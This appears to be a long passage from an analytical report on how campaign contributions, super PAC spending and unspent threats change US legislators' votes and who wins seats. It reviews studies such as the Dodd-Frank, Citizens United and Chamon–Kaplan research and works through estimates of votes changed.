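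Legislators who are about to retire can also have new reasons to please an industry. Ferguson and colleagues studied House Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened bank regulation, and who later faced votes to weaken it. In December 2014 the House voted on loosening a rule about banks' trading in derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on other assets. Of the 17 Democrats in the sample who were about to leave Congress, 10 sided with the banks, compared with 22 of the 107 who were staying.

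The researchers suspect that some departing members wanted jobs, while a few were running for the Senate and needed campaign money more than ever. Bronars and Lott looked at members' later careers for this reason. Either way, departing members' votes don't show how they would have voted with no financial interest.

In a draft of their paper on public attention, Balles and colleagues also report that retiring members did not respond more strongly to interest-group money when disasters filled the news. This is expected if members use the distraction to please donors without angering voters, since retiring members have less need to please either group.

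### Gifts around close votes

*Vote Buying in the US Congress* (Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski, 2019) avoids the problem of groups giving to members who already agree with them by looking at bills instead of members. One more vote is worth most to an interest group when the result is close, so a group that buys votes should buy just enough to win. If groups do this, more bills should barely pass than barely fail, and contributions should be higher around the narrow wins than around the narrow losses.

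ZEW's *Interest Groups in the US Influence Voting Behaviour on Contested Bills* found both in House roll calls from 1990 to 2014, counting contributions in the four weeks before and after each vote. The gap in contributions had already opened in the days before the vote, so it can't simply be a reward. It came mainly from gifts to members who voted yes and was concentrated on bills that interest groups were likely to care about. Small individual gifts, which are more likely to express sympathy, showed no such gap. The pattern tended to get stronger after *Citizens United*.

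The main alternative explanation is that party leaders count votes in advance and can hold a bill back until it has just enough support, which would produce many narrow wins without any money. Matter and colleagues answer that scheduling would not also make contributions jump. This answer is good but incomplete, because the bills that leaders push through narrowly are likely to be their party's priorities, and donors who support those priorities may give more as the vote approaches without changing anyone's mind. The method also can't identify which members changed their votes because of money, or how many did, so it gives better evidence that money changes votes than of the size of the effect.

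### The evidence on independent expenditures

None of these studies isolates outside spending, and the sugar study nearly excludes it. Grier and colleagues checked the super PACs that each backed just one of the 53 switchers and found only one gift from the sugar industry. Results for gifts of a few thousand dollars may not apply to a $5 million advertising campaign that the member cannot legally help to plan.

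The most direct evidence comes from *Quid pro quo in independent campaign support by special interest groups?* by Balles, Matter and Stutzer. They combined data on contributions and independent expenditures with House roll calls from 2005 to 2018 on more than 1,100 bills, and used records of which interest groups supported or opposed each bill. They found that independent expenditures were correlated with members' votes even after controlling for constituents' preferences and adding member fixed effects. They also tested whether local news coverage weakened the link where a newspaper's or television station's market closely matches the district, since voters there learn more about their member, but found little evidence that it did.

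A member's lasting beliefs can't produce this result, so it is harder to argue that the link exists only because donors give to members who already agree with them. But the abstract gives no effect size, so the result can't be converted into a number of votes. The link could also arise in several ways without the spending changing anyone's vote.

A member's views can change for reasons other than outside spending. Suppose a House member hears from a new employer in her district, becomes friendlier to cryptocurrency in 2015 and votes for a cryptocurrency bill that year. An industry group then spends $1 million supporting her in 2016. A fixed-effects estimate would include the change in her votes as an effect of the money unless the researcher also checked which came first. Even that check might not be enough, because the group could have responded to her public statements and spent the money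 before she cast a vote.

Changes in a district can affect both outside spending and how its member votes. Rocca and Clay found that super PACs favour close races. If a safe seat becomes competitive, outside groups start spending there, and the member may also move towards the centre to keep the seat. Spending and centrist votes would then rise together even if the groups had no influence on the member.

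The measured effect of independent expenditures may also include the effects of lobbying and direct contributions, because a group that advertises for a member is likely to be doing both at the same time. The study period spans the 2010 rulings that created super PACs, so the kind of outside spending differs between the early and later years. Better evidence would require spending that changed for reasons unrelated to the member, such as a donor's sudden bankruptcy.

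### From odds to votes: the Dodd-Frank study

The Dodd-Frank study is the best-known source for a figure that includes outside money. Ferguson and colleagues followed the Democrats who had voted for the law through five House votes, held between October 2013 and January 2015, on measures that would have weakened financial regulation. Between 104 and 124 of them took part in each vote. Only three sided with the banks on two of the votes, but 36, 17 and 32 did on the other three.

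The researchers added up everything each member received from the financial industry, including outside money. They controlled for how conservative the member was, whether the member sat on the committee that oversees banks, and whether the member was leaving Congress. They estimated that each additional $100,000 raised the odds of a pro-bank vote by 13.9%.

Odds are the probability of a yes vote divided by the probability of a no vote, so a member with a 50% chance of voting yes has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 13.9% gives 1.139, which is a probability of 53.2% (1.139 / 2.139). The extra $100,000 therefore adds about 3 percentage points. For a member with a 5% chance of voting yes, the same money raises the odds from 0.0526 (5 / 95) to 0.0599, which is a probability of 5.7%, an increase of less than one point.

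| Chance of a pro-bank vote before the extra money | After $100,000 more | After $300,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 53.2% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 93.0% |

A large change in odds can therefore barely change the probability of a vote when a member has already decided. LegBranch's *Simulating Elizabeth Colbert Busch's Vote on "The Workforce Democracy and Fairness Act"* used a statistical model to predict how a Democratic candidate would have voted on an anti-union bill. Her predicted chance of voting yes was 99.6% with no union money and 99.2% with $30,000. The money halved the odds of a yes vote, from 249 to 124, but that vote was still almost certain.

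The standard error of the 13.9% figure implies that the true increase could plausibly be from about 3% to 26%, which would move a member at 50% to somewhere between 51% and 56%.

The 32 Democrats who sided with the banks in December 2014 had received an average of $335,500 from finance, compared with $116,900 for those who did not. The estimate implies that a member who received $335,500 and had a 50% chance of voting with the banks would have had a 39% chance without the money. If all 32 were like that, finance money would have changed about seven of their votes. If their chances with the money had been 25% instead, it would have changed about nine. That many votes could decide a close bill, but by this rough calculation most of the 32 would have voted the same way without the money.

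Even seven may be too many. The design is better than an ordinary regression because everyone in the sample had supported the original law. But some centrists may have supported it reluctantly, out of party loyalty, and banks could have sought out those members. Instead of using member fixed effects, the model gives each member a separate starting point and assumes it is unrelated to the money, which is wrong if banks gave more to members who already leaned their way. The totals also include money that arrived after some of the votes. The total for the June 2014 vote, for instance, covers the whole 2013–2014 election cycle. A later paper, *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar approach to cryptocurrency votes.

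### A range for forecasting

These results allow a rough estimate of conversion on a typical contested vote. The surveys suggest that money has some effect on a quarter to a third of roll calls. On those votes, the Dodd-Frank calculation gives a low estimate of seven to nine members moved, or about 2% of the House. The sugar votes give a high estimate of about 6% of the members who voted in 2018, if money caused half of the 47 switches towards the industry. The half is a guess, but attributing all 47 to money would ignore lobbying and party pressure.

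Multiplying the low figures together gives 0.5% of members, and multiplying the high ones gives 2%, or an average of two to nine votes in the House and no more than two in the Senate. The best estimate is close to zero for a prominent vote that divides the parties, but about 25 House votes is a reasonable upper limit for a technical bill that few voters have heard of, with money on only one side.

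The same range is a sensible but less certain starting point for outside spending. Outside spending could have a stronger effect than contributions because the sums are larger, or a weaker one because coordination is banned and voters may resent the advertising.

The Dodd-Frank estimate comes from members who mostly received a few hundred thousand dollars or less, so it is weak evidence for the effect of super PAC budgets ten or twenty times as large. If its 13.9% increase in the odds per $100,000 compounded all the way to $5 million, the odds of a yes vote would rise more than 600-fold, taking a member from a 5% chance of voting yes to 97%.

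An implausible result like this is one sign that an estimate is inflated, and a technology vote provides another example. *Fifty Shades of Green* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2017), the earlier version of the Dodd-Frank study, also examined a 2006 House vote on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. According to the passage Courthouse News quoted, each $1,000 from companies that favoured net neutrality, such as Google, cut the odds of voting against it by 24%. At that rate, $10,000 would reduce a member's probability of voting against it from 50% to 6%.

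Each dollar from the companies on the other side had only about a ninth of the effect. Perhaps the opponents had already given so much that another $1,000 hardly mattered, but it is at least as likely that the supporters gave to members who already agreed with them.

Press reports can inflate the figure further. The Intercept's *How Much Does a Politician Cost?* (2017) reported the same result as making members "24 percent more likely" to vote for net neutrality. A member with a 50% chance of voting for it would rise to about 57%, not 62%. The mistaken reading would put a member who started at 90% at 112%.

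Readers can find other reasons to doubt an estimate by checking the method. An estimate deserves less trust if it shrinks sharply when the researcher adds ideology or member fixed effects, as the labour result did, from 6 points to nothing. The same is true if it counts money that arrived after the vote, leaves out donors on the other side, or comes from a bill the researcher picked because the money had already made news.

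## Estimating whether money changes who holds the seat

Estimates of conversion leave out selection, in which money changes who wins the seat. Measuring selection starts with estimating how much the money raised a candidate's chance of winning.

### Why win rates mislead

The share of a super PAC's candidates who won is a poor guide to what its money did, because a group can back candidates who were going to win anyway. People often judge super PACs by this share, including Fairshake and the AI networks.

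Suppose a group backs 50 sitting members in safe seats, and its advertising raises each member's chance of winning from 95% to 96%. About 48 of the 50 will win, but the advertising will have added only half a seat on average. If the group had instead backed 50 candidates and raised each one's chance from 30% to 40%, about 30 would have lost, but the advertising would have added five seats on average.

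A group's candidates may also win because their party is having a good year. *Money Talks* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2012) reports that three groups connected with Art Pope, who ran a chain of discount stores, targeted 27 state legislative races in North Carolina in 2010, and Republicans won 20 of them. The party took both chambers for the first time since 1870. But Republicans gained seats all over the country that year, including in states whose campaign finance laws hadn't changed. Some of the 20 would have won without Pope's groups, but we can't tell how many from the total.

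An analyst needs to estimate how much the money changes a candidate's chance of winning. Comparing races that drew more money with races that drew less doesn't measure this. Harvey (2019) points out in *Is Campaign Spending a Cause or an Effect?* that campaigns tend to spend more when they are falling behind, which can make useful advertising look useless. A large bank balance can also discourage a strong opponent from running, even if the money goes unspent.

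Gulati and Farrar-Myers (2017) probably ran into this problem in *The Impact of Outside Group Expenditures in U.S. House Elections, 2010-2014*. They studied the contested House races in three elections and concluded that outside spending had no effect on the result, whether or not an incumbent was running. In 2012, a tenfold rise in outside spending for the incumbent was even associated with a vote share about a third of a point lower, probably because groups rushed to help incumbents who were already in trouble rather than because the advertising drove voters away.

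### What happened when states lost their bans

Better evidence comes from the state bans that *Citizens United* voided, because no candidate or donor controlled when they ended. Twenty-three states had banned independent expenditures by corporations, and most of those had also banned union spending. (Researchers classify one or two states differently.) The other 27 states had no such bans, so researchers can compare how election results changed in the two groups over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes a national swing that affects both.

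The ruling brought in more money. Among 15 states with consistent records, independent expenditures in state elections rose by 127% in those that lost their bans and by 48% in the rest (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021, *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*). In the states that lost their bans, corporations' share of combined corporate and union spending rose from 44% to 68%. Since corporations tend to favour Republicans and unions favour Democrats, researchers expected Republicans to gain.

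Klumpp and colleagues tested this on 31,080 state legislative races from 2000 to 2010. Their raw figures show the method at work.

| States | Races won by Republicans, 2008 | Races won by Republicans, 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their bans in 2010 | 42.0% | 53.3% | +11.3 points |
| Had no bans | 47.5% | 54.1% | +6.6 points |

Republicans gained 4.7 points more where the bans ended. After adjusting for incumbents, income, education and race, the researchers estimated that ending the bans raised a Republican's chance of winning by 3.1 points, or by 2.0 points when they also held the number of candidates and direct contributions fixed. The effect was clear in state houses, but the estimates for state senates were mostly too uncertain to show one. The researchers estimate that the end of the bans explains 17–24% of the Republican surge in state house seats in the affected states.

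The published version, *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016), estimates the effect in state house races at about 4 points overall and at 10 or more in several states. Harvey notes that it also found Republican incumbents more likely to run again and Democrats less likely to contest seats. Part of the effect may come from who decides to run, which a study of advertising alone would miss.

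Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, used the same comparison and also found that Republicans won more. Their 2017 summary of an earlier draft, *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* in The Monkey Cage, reported that Republicans gained three to four points in vote share and five points in their share of seats, which would be about 22 seats in the US House.

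*How “Citizens United” Changed Our Politics* (Craig, 2017) reports that the gain was as much as 12 points in states with weak unions and strong corporations, such as Texas, Mississippi and the Carolinas. Researchers could detect no gain in states with strong unions, such as California, New York and Illinois. We would expect this pattern if money caused the change, because strong unions could answer corporate spending with their own.

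One reason for caution about the exact figures is that Republicans started lower in the states that lost their bans, winning 42.0% of races against 47.5% in the other states, and finished almost level. A party with more seats left to win can gain more in a good year, regardless of spending law. Klumpp and colleagues still found an effect of 2.4 points in state houses when they allowed each state its own trend over time, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

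Studies that run well past 2010 may also count Republican seats that came from new district maps, which the party that won in 2010 often drew. If the money won the majority that drew the maps, those seats are a result of the money, but they don't show how well the next advertisement will work.

### How solid the effect is

*The Impact of Citizens United* (Balles, 2024) found a similar effect in governors' races, where the end of the bans raised the Republican share of television advertisements by 11 points and the Republican vote by 7–11 points. Turnout fell by 3.5–5 points in states that had banned only corporate spending, so the advertising may have worked partly by keeping some voters at home. But an earlier draft, *Political Advertising by Special Interest Groups and Voter Participation* (Balles, 2022), also found a large gain in votes but no rise in the Republican share of advertisements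 after allowing for different trends before 2010. It is therefore unclear whether a Republican advantage in advertising explains the gain in votes.

The 1976 ruling in *Buckley v. Valeo* provides a rough check because it struck down limits on campaigns' own spending in 26 states. Harvey found that the average Republican vote share in state legislative races then rose by almost five points in those states and stayed level in the others. The Republican vote in US House elections rose only where the state held its own elections at the same time, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, candidates spent this money, and they can plan advertising in ways that super PACs cannot.

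The main contrary result comes from La Raja and Schaffner (2012), *The (Non-)Effects of Campaign Finance Spending Bans on Macro Political Outcomes*, which studies the introduction of spending bans rather than their removal. It covers elections in 49 states from 1935 to 2009, a period in which 20 states began to ban corporate spending. Its model predicts that Republicans would hold 46.5% of lower-chamber seats without a spending ban and 45.9% with a ban on corporate spending, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of state tax revenue from corporations also hardly changed.

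They suggest two reasons. Groups that can't spend in one way find another, and rival groups tend to match each other's spending until neither gains an advantage. If these explanations are right, the 2010 studies may have covered a period when unions had not yet matched business spending.

I think the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

 

Legislators chose when to pass the bans, whereas the Supreme Court removed them everywhere on the same day. Corporations also did little independent spending in most of the years La Raja and Schaffner studied, so a ban had little to stop, and super PACs did not yet exist. La Raja and Schaffner add that their statistical method may underestimate real effects. But Colorado's voters imposed a ban by ballot in 2002, so its legislators didn't choose the timing, and the results there were no different.

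The 2010 studies are the better guide for forecasting the effect of super PACs. They suggest that having more money raises a side's chance of winning by roughly two to five percentage points, averaged over all of a state's legislative races. Most of those races are never close, so the effect in competitive races could be much larger. If only a fifth of races were competitive and money had no effect in the others, an average rise of 3 points would mean a rise of 15 points in the competitive ones.

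Researchers agree less about whether the money changed what kind of Republican won. According to Harvey's summary, Harvey and Mattia (2019) compared the same groups of states and found that the ruling led to more conservative Republican legislators. Abdul-Razzak and colleagues found that legislatures became more conservative because they gained Republicans, and found no effect on polarisation. If money only changes which party wins a seat, it has little effect on technology bills that divide each party internally, but if it also changes which of a party's candidates win, it can affect those bills too.

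### From seats to laws

Donors care about seats mainly because of the laws that follow. Gilens and colleagues compared each affected state with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of unaffected states whose laws had moved in step with that state's before 2010. They treated the gap that opened afterwards as the effect of the ruling. From 2010 to 2016, the top corporate income tax rate averaged about 4% below the twins' rate, the equivalent of about 6.7% instead of 7%. The gap was about 8% in the eight states that had banned only corporate spending. Rules on lawsuits also moved in business's favour.

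Laws on abortion, gun control and the government's power to take private property did not change significantly. If the ruling had worked only by electing more Republicans, abortion and gun laws should have changed too. The researchers also controlled for which party ran the state. Their results suggest that money did something besides changing how many seats each party held, perhaps by favouring more pro-business candidates or influencing sitting members.

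Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling through 2020 and found no statistically significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or the tax breaks states offer individual companies. Their best estimate for the top corporate rate was still a cut of 5%, slightly larger than the one Gilens and colleagues found, so the two teams disagree mostly about how certain the effect is.

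They disagree partly because they use different methods. Slattery and colleagues compared percentage changes in the affected states with those in all the others, and argue that building synthetic twins leaves too much to the researcher's judgement. Their method has a wide margin of error, so it can rule out cuts larger than about 10–20% but can't distinguish a 5% cut from no cut. The published version, *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), accordingly allows for a "moderate economic effect" on corporate rates and revenue.

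The two studies disagree more sharply about the states that had banned only corporate spending. Gilens and colleagues found the largest cut there, while Slattery and colleagues found an effect closer to zero. A cut of about 5% is still a reasonable best guess, but there is a real chance that the true effect is zero. The studies aren't independent evidence, because they analyse the same event in mostly the same states.

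Other work on policy is just as divided. Werner and Coleman found that states' spending rules had minimal effects on minimum wages, income inequality and officials' liberalism between 1977 and 2006, according to Coleman (2012). Akey and colleagues found that states that lost their spending bans had lighter regulation and more political turnover. Pastore (2026), in the college journal article *Money and State Politics*, found that those states moved further from liberal policies. None of these studies covers technology law, where a single bill can matter more than a shift in a state's average policy.

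### What a dollar of advertising buys

The state studies measure the whole effect of a change in the law, including its effect on who runs. A forecaster also needs to know what one advertising campaign does in one race. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment in Texas with about $2 million of television and radio advertising for the governor, randomly assigning when it ran in each area and how heavily. The television advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect faded within about a week. Money spent in the last days before a vote should therefore affect the result more than the same amount spent months earlier.

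Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018) compared neighbouring places across television market boundaries, where similar voters saw different numbers of presidential advertisements. A typical increase in one side's advertising advantage moved the margin between the candidates by about half a percentage point and had almost no effect on total turnout.

The House figures give a very rough price per vote. On the most generous reading of Gulati and Farrar-Myers' estimates, a tenfold rise in outside spending, such as from $100,000 to $1 million, moved the vote by about 0.6 points. In a district with 250,000 voters, that is 1,500 votes, or $600 each for the extra $900,000. The true price is probably lower, because groups spend most on candidates in trouble, which makes the spending look less effective than it is. The price also probably rises with spending, because the tenth advertisement a voter sees is likely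 to do less than the first.

The same money should have more effect in a primary than in a general election. Fewer people vote, so 1,500 votes would be 2.5% of a primary with 60,000 voters. More importantly, voters in a general election can rely on the party label. A lifelong Democrat who knows nothing about either candidate will usually vote for the Democrat, and an advertisement would have to change that habit. In a Democratic primary, every candidate has the same label and many voters know little else about them, so most of what they know may come from an advertisement.

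Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, and estimated that its average effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. Persuasion worked more often in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. Few of these experiments tested television, so they are better evidence for this reasoning than for any particular number.

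The effect of a change in vote share on the chance of winning depends on how close the race is and how uncertain the result is. If a general election forecast is typically off by five points and advertising adds half a point, a candidate expected to get 49% goes from a 42% chance of winning to 46%, while a candidate expected to get 60% goes from 97.7% to 98.2%.

Primaries are harder to predict. If the typical error is eight points and the advertising adds three, a candidate expected to get 48% of the vote goes from a 40% chance of winning to 55%. A 15-point rise in the chance of winning is plausible only for heavy spending in a close primary, and it assumes that nobody runs advertising in response. In New York's 12th district, where the two AI networks spent against each other, much of the effect may have cancelled out.

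### Replacing members or moving them

In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) devised a way to test whether stronger support for one party makes whoever wins the seat vote differently or only changes which candidate wins. They used US House elections from 1946 to 1995 and members' scores from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates them from 0 to 100.

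The study compared districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost. Chance largely decides such close races, so the two sets of districts should be alike in other ways. At the next election, Democrats were about 48 percentage points more likely to win the districts they had barely won, mainly because they now had a sitting member there. Democrats were therefore stronger in those districts for reasons unrelated to what the voters believed.

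If politicians adjust their positions to the strength of the other side, a Republican who wins where Democrats are strong should vote more liberally than other Republicans. The researchers tested this by checking whether replacing one party's member with the other's was enough to explain the later scores. Democrats and Republicans from these close districts differed by about 48 points in their scores. One set of districts was 48 percentage points more likely to elect a Democrat, so replacement alone predicts a gap of about 23 points between the two sets. The actual gap was about 21, so there was no sign that members also changed their positions. Elections seemed to affect votes almost entirely by choosing who served.

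The same accounting works for outside spending. Suppose a friendly candidate has a 70% chance of voting for an industry's bill, and the rival has a 50% chance. Without outside spending, the friendly candidate has a 40% chance of winning, so the chance of a yes vote from the seat is 58% (0.40 × 70 + 0.60 × 50). If the spending raises the candidate's chance of winning to 55%, the chance of a yes vote rises to 61%. That 3-point rise is the selection effect, which equals the 15-point increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the 20-point gap between the candidates (0.15 × 20). If members in seats like this one voted yes 66% of the time after the spending, the other 5 points would have to come from members changing their positions.

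Researchers could apply this test to the states that lost their bans. If Republicans gained 5% of the seats and the parties' support for a business bill differed by 80 points, selection would add 4 points to the bill's support. Any further rise would be a sign of conversion or threat.

Lee, Moretti and Butler's result is a reason not to assume that electoral pressure changes how members vote, but it may not hold for technology. They used broad voting scores, which mostly reflect issues that define the parties. A member with firm views on taxes may have none on stablecoins, and could easily change position on that issue. Their test also concerns pressure from voters, who can't offer a member what a donor can.

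There is some evidence that money influences legislators more than voters did in that study. Babenko (2025) found that after *Citizens United* legislators' votes followed the preferences of the wealthy more closely, especially on fiscal bills and among members who relied most on the richest 1% of donors. The paper uses donors' deaths to test whether the money was the cause, because a death cuts off contributions for reasons unrelated to how the member votes. This evidence concerns direct contributions, though, so it only indirectly supports the idea that super PACs influence how sitting members vote.

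### Working out the number of votes

The expected number of votes that selection changes on a bill is the number of races, multiplied by the increase in the backed candidate's chance of winning and by the difference between the candidates' chances of voting the spender's way. Suppose a network spends heavily in 30 primaries, raises its candidate's chance of winning by 15 points in each, and backs candidates who are 20 points more likely than their rivals to vote its way. On average, the money changes the winner in 4.5 races (30 × 0.15) and changes 0.9 votes on the bill (4.5 × 0.20).

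The 0.9 figure is an average. If each of the 30 races has a 3% chance of turning a no into a yes, there is a 40% chance that the money changes no votes (0.97 to the 30th power). The calculation assumes that whoever wins the primary wins the seat. If the general elections were even contests, the figure would fall by about half.

The 20-point gap needs as much scrutiny as the 15-point rise. Candidates in the same party often agree, and because the loser has no record in Congress to compare with the winner's, an analyst has to infer the loser's votes from questionnaires, speeches or a record in state government. In New York's 12th district, both Alex Bores and Micah Lasher campaigned on AI safety. If they would have voted alike on nine out of ten AI bills, advertising would have changed only one vote in ten even if it had certainly decided the race, though it may also have kept out a member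 who would have written such bills.

The gap can be much wider when the candidates come from different parties. On a bill that splits the House by party, a Democrat and a Republican might differ by 80 points instead of 20. With the other figures unchanged, the 30 races would yield 3.6 votes. But a 15-point rise in a candidate's chance of winning is much harder to achieve in a general election, and a more realistic 3 points would yield 0.7 votes.

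| Assumed races | Rise in chance of winning | Gap between candidates' votes | Votes changed per bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 close primaries | 15 points | 20 points | 0.9 |
| 10 close primaries and 20 safe ones | 15 points in the close ones, 1 in the safe ones | 20 points | 0.3 |
| 30 general elections, party-line bill | 15 points | 80 points | 3.6 |
| 30 general elections, party-line bill | 3 points | 80 points | 0.7 |
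| 30 general elections, bill that splits both parties | 3 points | 10 points | 0.1 |

Backing both parties can reduce the effect further. If a network helps elect 15 Democrats and 15 Republicans in general elections, the votes it gains on a party-line bill from one group roughly cancel those it loses from the other. A network that wants votes from both parties gets more from primaries, where it can help friendlier candidates in each party without changing the balance between the parties. But a few general-election seats could have a larger effect if they decide which party controls a closely divided House, and therefore which bills come to a vote.

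Selection also lasts longer than most kinds of influence. A member who wins a safe seat may hold it for a decade and vote on dozens of technology bills without further spending. If a network changed 0.9 votes in each of five elections and every winner stayed, the total would reach 4.5 votes. That is within the earlier estimate of two to nine House votes for conversion on an average contested bill, but it would take ten years to build up.

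## Estimating the effect of threats and of bills that never reach a vote

Estimates of conversion and selection rely on recorded spending and votes, so they mostly miss the effects of threats, which can influence legislators without any spending, and of agenda control, which happens before any vote.

### How an unspent threat could work

Tullock's puzzle is that industries give so little when they seem to gain so much. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) offer one solution in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. Earlier models mostly treated a contribution as a deal between a group and the candidate who receives it. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the group can also make its payments to one candidate depend on what the opponent does.

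The model has two candidates, the voters and one interest group. The group wants a favour that voters dislike, such as a subsidy, and doesn't care who wins the election. The candidates care only about winning. A candidate who supports the favour loses votes among people who follow policy, but can use campaign money to gain votes among people who respond to advertising. The group first announces what it will pay each candidate, depending on what both of them promise. The candidates then decide how far to support the favour, and the group pays as announced.

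Suppose the group can give any candidate at most $10,000. It offers the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. By agreeing, she gains $2,000 and avoids facing $10,000, so she will concede as much as she would for a $12,000 gift. The weaker candidate also has a reason to concede. If he agrees, his opponent receives $2,000 instead of $10,000, so agreeing is worth $8,000 to him. The group gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000, and only the $2,000 appears in the FEC's records.

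In a close race, the group may not need to pay anyone. It can threaten to give $10,000 to each candidate's opponent, and both candidates will concede to avoid the disadvantage. In a lopsided race, the group prefers to pay the likely winner, because a promise from someone who will probably lose is worth little.

Chamon and Kaplan use the sugar industry to show how much larger threatened contributions could be than actual ones. The sugar programme was worth about $1 billion a year to producers in 1998, while the industry's 17 PACs gave House candidates $1.2 million over the two-year election cycle. Eleven of those PACs still had at least $10,000 in reserve. If each of the eleven had threatened to give $10,000 to the opponent of any House winner who refused to help, every winner would have faced threats totalling $110,000. Over 435 seats, that comes to about $48 million, or 40 times what all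 17 PACs actually gave.

This calculation counts the same reserves once for each of the 435 members, which is valid only if very few of them refuse. The PACs held about $800,000 in total, enough to carry out the full threat against about seven members. If 30 members had defied the industry together, each would have had roughly a one in four chance of being targeted. A member's fear should therefore depend partly on how many colleagues seem ready to refuse too.

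Contribution limits capped each PAC's threat at $10,000, but independent expenditures have no limit. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that the 2010 court rulings must have increased interest groups' influence, although they can't tell whether spending should rise. A large group might even spend less, because its threats would be enough. If they are right, a super PAC's total spending is a poor measure of its influence.

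The model leaves out some things that would weaken a threat. It has only one interest group, but a member threatened by one AI network might expect its rival to defend her. It also assumes that the group will do what it announced. Attacking a member after she has voted the wrong way costs money and can't change that vote, so she may doubt that the attack will come. A group that expects to return to Congress every year has a better reason to follow through, because other members will see whether it does.

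Attacks can also turn a party against the group. *Either with Us or Against Us* compared 5,578 positions that companies took on 745 bills with members' votes. When a company favoured one party, that party's members were more likely to side with it, but the other party's members moved away from it by almost as much. A group that carries out its threats mainly against Democrats may therefore lose the votes of other Democrats.

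### What the pattern of giving shows

Chamon and Kaplan tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. They treated PACs that gave each party between 25% and 75% of their money as special interests, which want a policy regardless of who supplies it. They treated the rest as partisan groups, which want a particular side to win. The model predicts that special interests will give mainly to likely winners and never to both candidates in a race. A group that gave $2,000 to one candidate and $1,000 to the other could get the same support by giving $1,000 to the first and nothing to the second.

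The results mostly fit. Older models imply that a special interest should split its money evenly between the candidates in the closest races, but only 7.4% of special-interest money in those races went to gifts that cancelled each other out. The two types of PAC also chose different races, as the table shows. Each figure compares a candidate's average receipts from that type of PAC with the average for all candidates in the same election cycle.

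| | Winners with over 60% of the vote | Candidates with 49–51% of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Special-interest PACs | 1.65 times the average | 1.30 times |
| Partisan PACs | 1.23 times the average | 2.26 times |

These patterns are what we would expect if groups used threats, but they could have other explanations. A company that only wants meetings would also give to people who are likely to be in office, and it would avoid funding both sides because neither candidate would appreciate its support for the other. The data cover only the money that PACs gave, so they can't show that members responded to money that PACs held back.

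Chamon and Kaplan also cite the tobacco industry, which gave Democrats 49% of its PAC money in 1990 and 21% by 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits that hurt it. The two largest tobacco PACs kept giving mostly to safe winners, which suggests they weren't just trying to elect Republicans. The shift away from Democrats looks like punishment, but it doesn't show that any Democrat changed position to avoid it. Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge that explicit threats are hard to document.

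### Telling a threat from no influence

If a member votes for an industry's bill and the industry spent nothing in her race, the records look the same whether she feared the industry would spend against her or simply liked the bill. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, compare the problem to judging the role of guns in robberies by counting only the guns that robbers fired.

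Comparing the members a group attacked with the rest can even suggest that its money had the opposite effect. Suppose 60 of a chamber's 100 members already support a bill. A super PAC's threats frighten ten of the 40 opponents into voting yes, and it attacks three of the 30 who hold out. None of the three votes yes, compared with 70 of the other 97, or 72%, so the spending appears to have lost the group votes even though its threats gained ten.

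A better approach is to look for a change after an event that made the threat more believable, such as a colleague's defeat. Observers have treated Katie Porter's loss in California's 2024 Senate primary, after heavy cryptocurrency spending against her, as this kind of warning. The analyst compares how vulnerable members' positions on the subject changed after the defeat with how the positions of members with little to fear changed. If support for the industry rises from 40% to 55% among vulnerable members and from 45% to 50% among safe ones, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points (15 minus 5), or four votes among 40 vulnerable members.

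If a colleague lost after opposing cryptocurrency, other members may also conclude that opposing it is unpopular with voters. The content of the advertisements can help distinguish this from fear of the donors. Technology groups often attack or praise candidates over other subjects, as Leading the Future did with its advertisements about Trump's movement. If the campaign against the loser never mentioned technology, the result was weak evidence of what voters think of it, and a later shift on technology bills is more likely to come from fear of the donors. The analyst should also check whether the same members shifted as much on unrelated bills, which would suggest a general change in the political mood.

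The test assumes that vulnerable members have more to lose from an attack. Suppose an attack would cut one member's chance of winning her primary from 70% to 55% and a safer colleague's from 99% to 97%. If each sees a 20% chance that a no vote will bring the attack, voting no lowers the first member's chance of winning by 3 points (0.20 × 15) and the colleague's by 0.4 points. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, candidates care only about winning, so a safe candidate concedes as much as a vulnerable one to avoid the same attack. Real members also care about policy, and a 0.4-point risk is probably too small to make many of them abandon a position they hold firmly.

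An analyst should measure how vulnerable members are to the kind of attack the group makes. A Democrat in a strongly Democratic district has little to fear from a Republican but may have barely won the last primary. If a network spends mostly in primaries, the analyst should rank members by their primary results, their own campaign funds and whether a serious challenger has appeared.

About a third of Senate seats come up for election every two years, on a schedule senators don't choose, so researchers can compare senators by how soon they face voters. If threats matter, those facing the next election should change their positions more than those with four or six years left. But senators also pay more attention to ordinary voters as an election approaches, and with only about 33 senators in each group, a shift of two or three votes could be chance. Members who have announced their retirement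 are another comparison, since nobody can threaten their next campaign.

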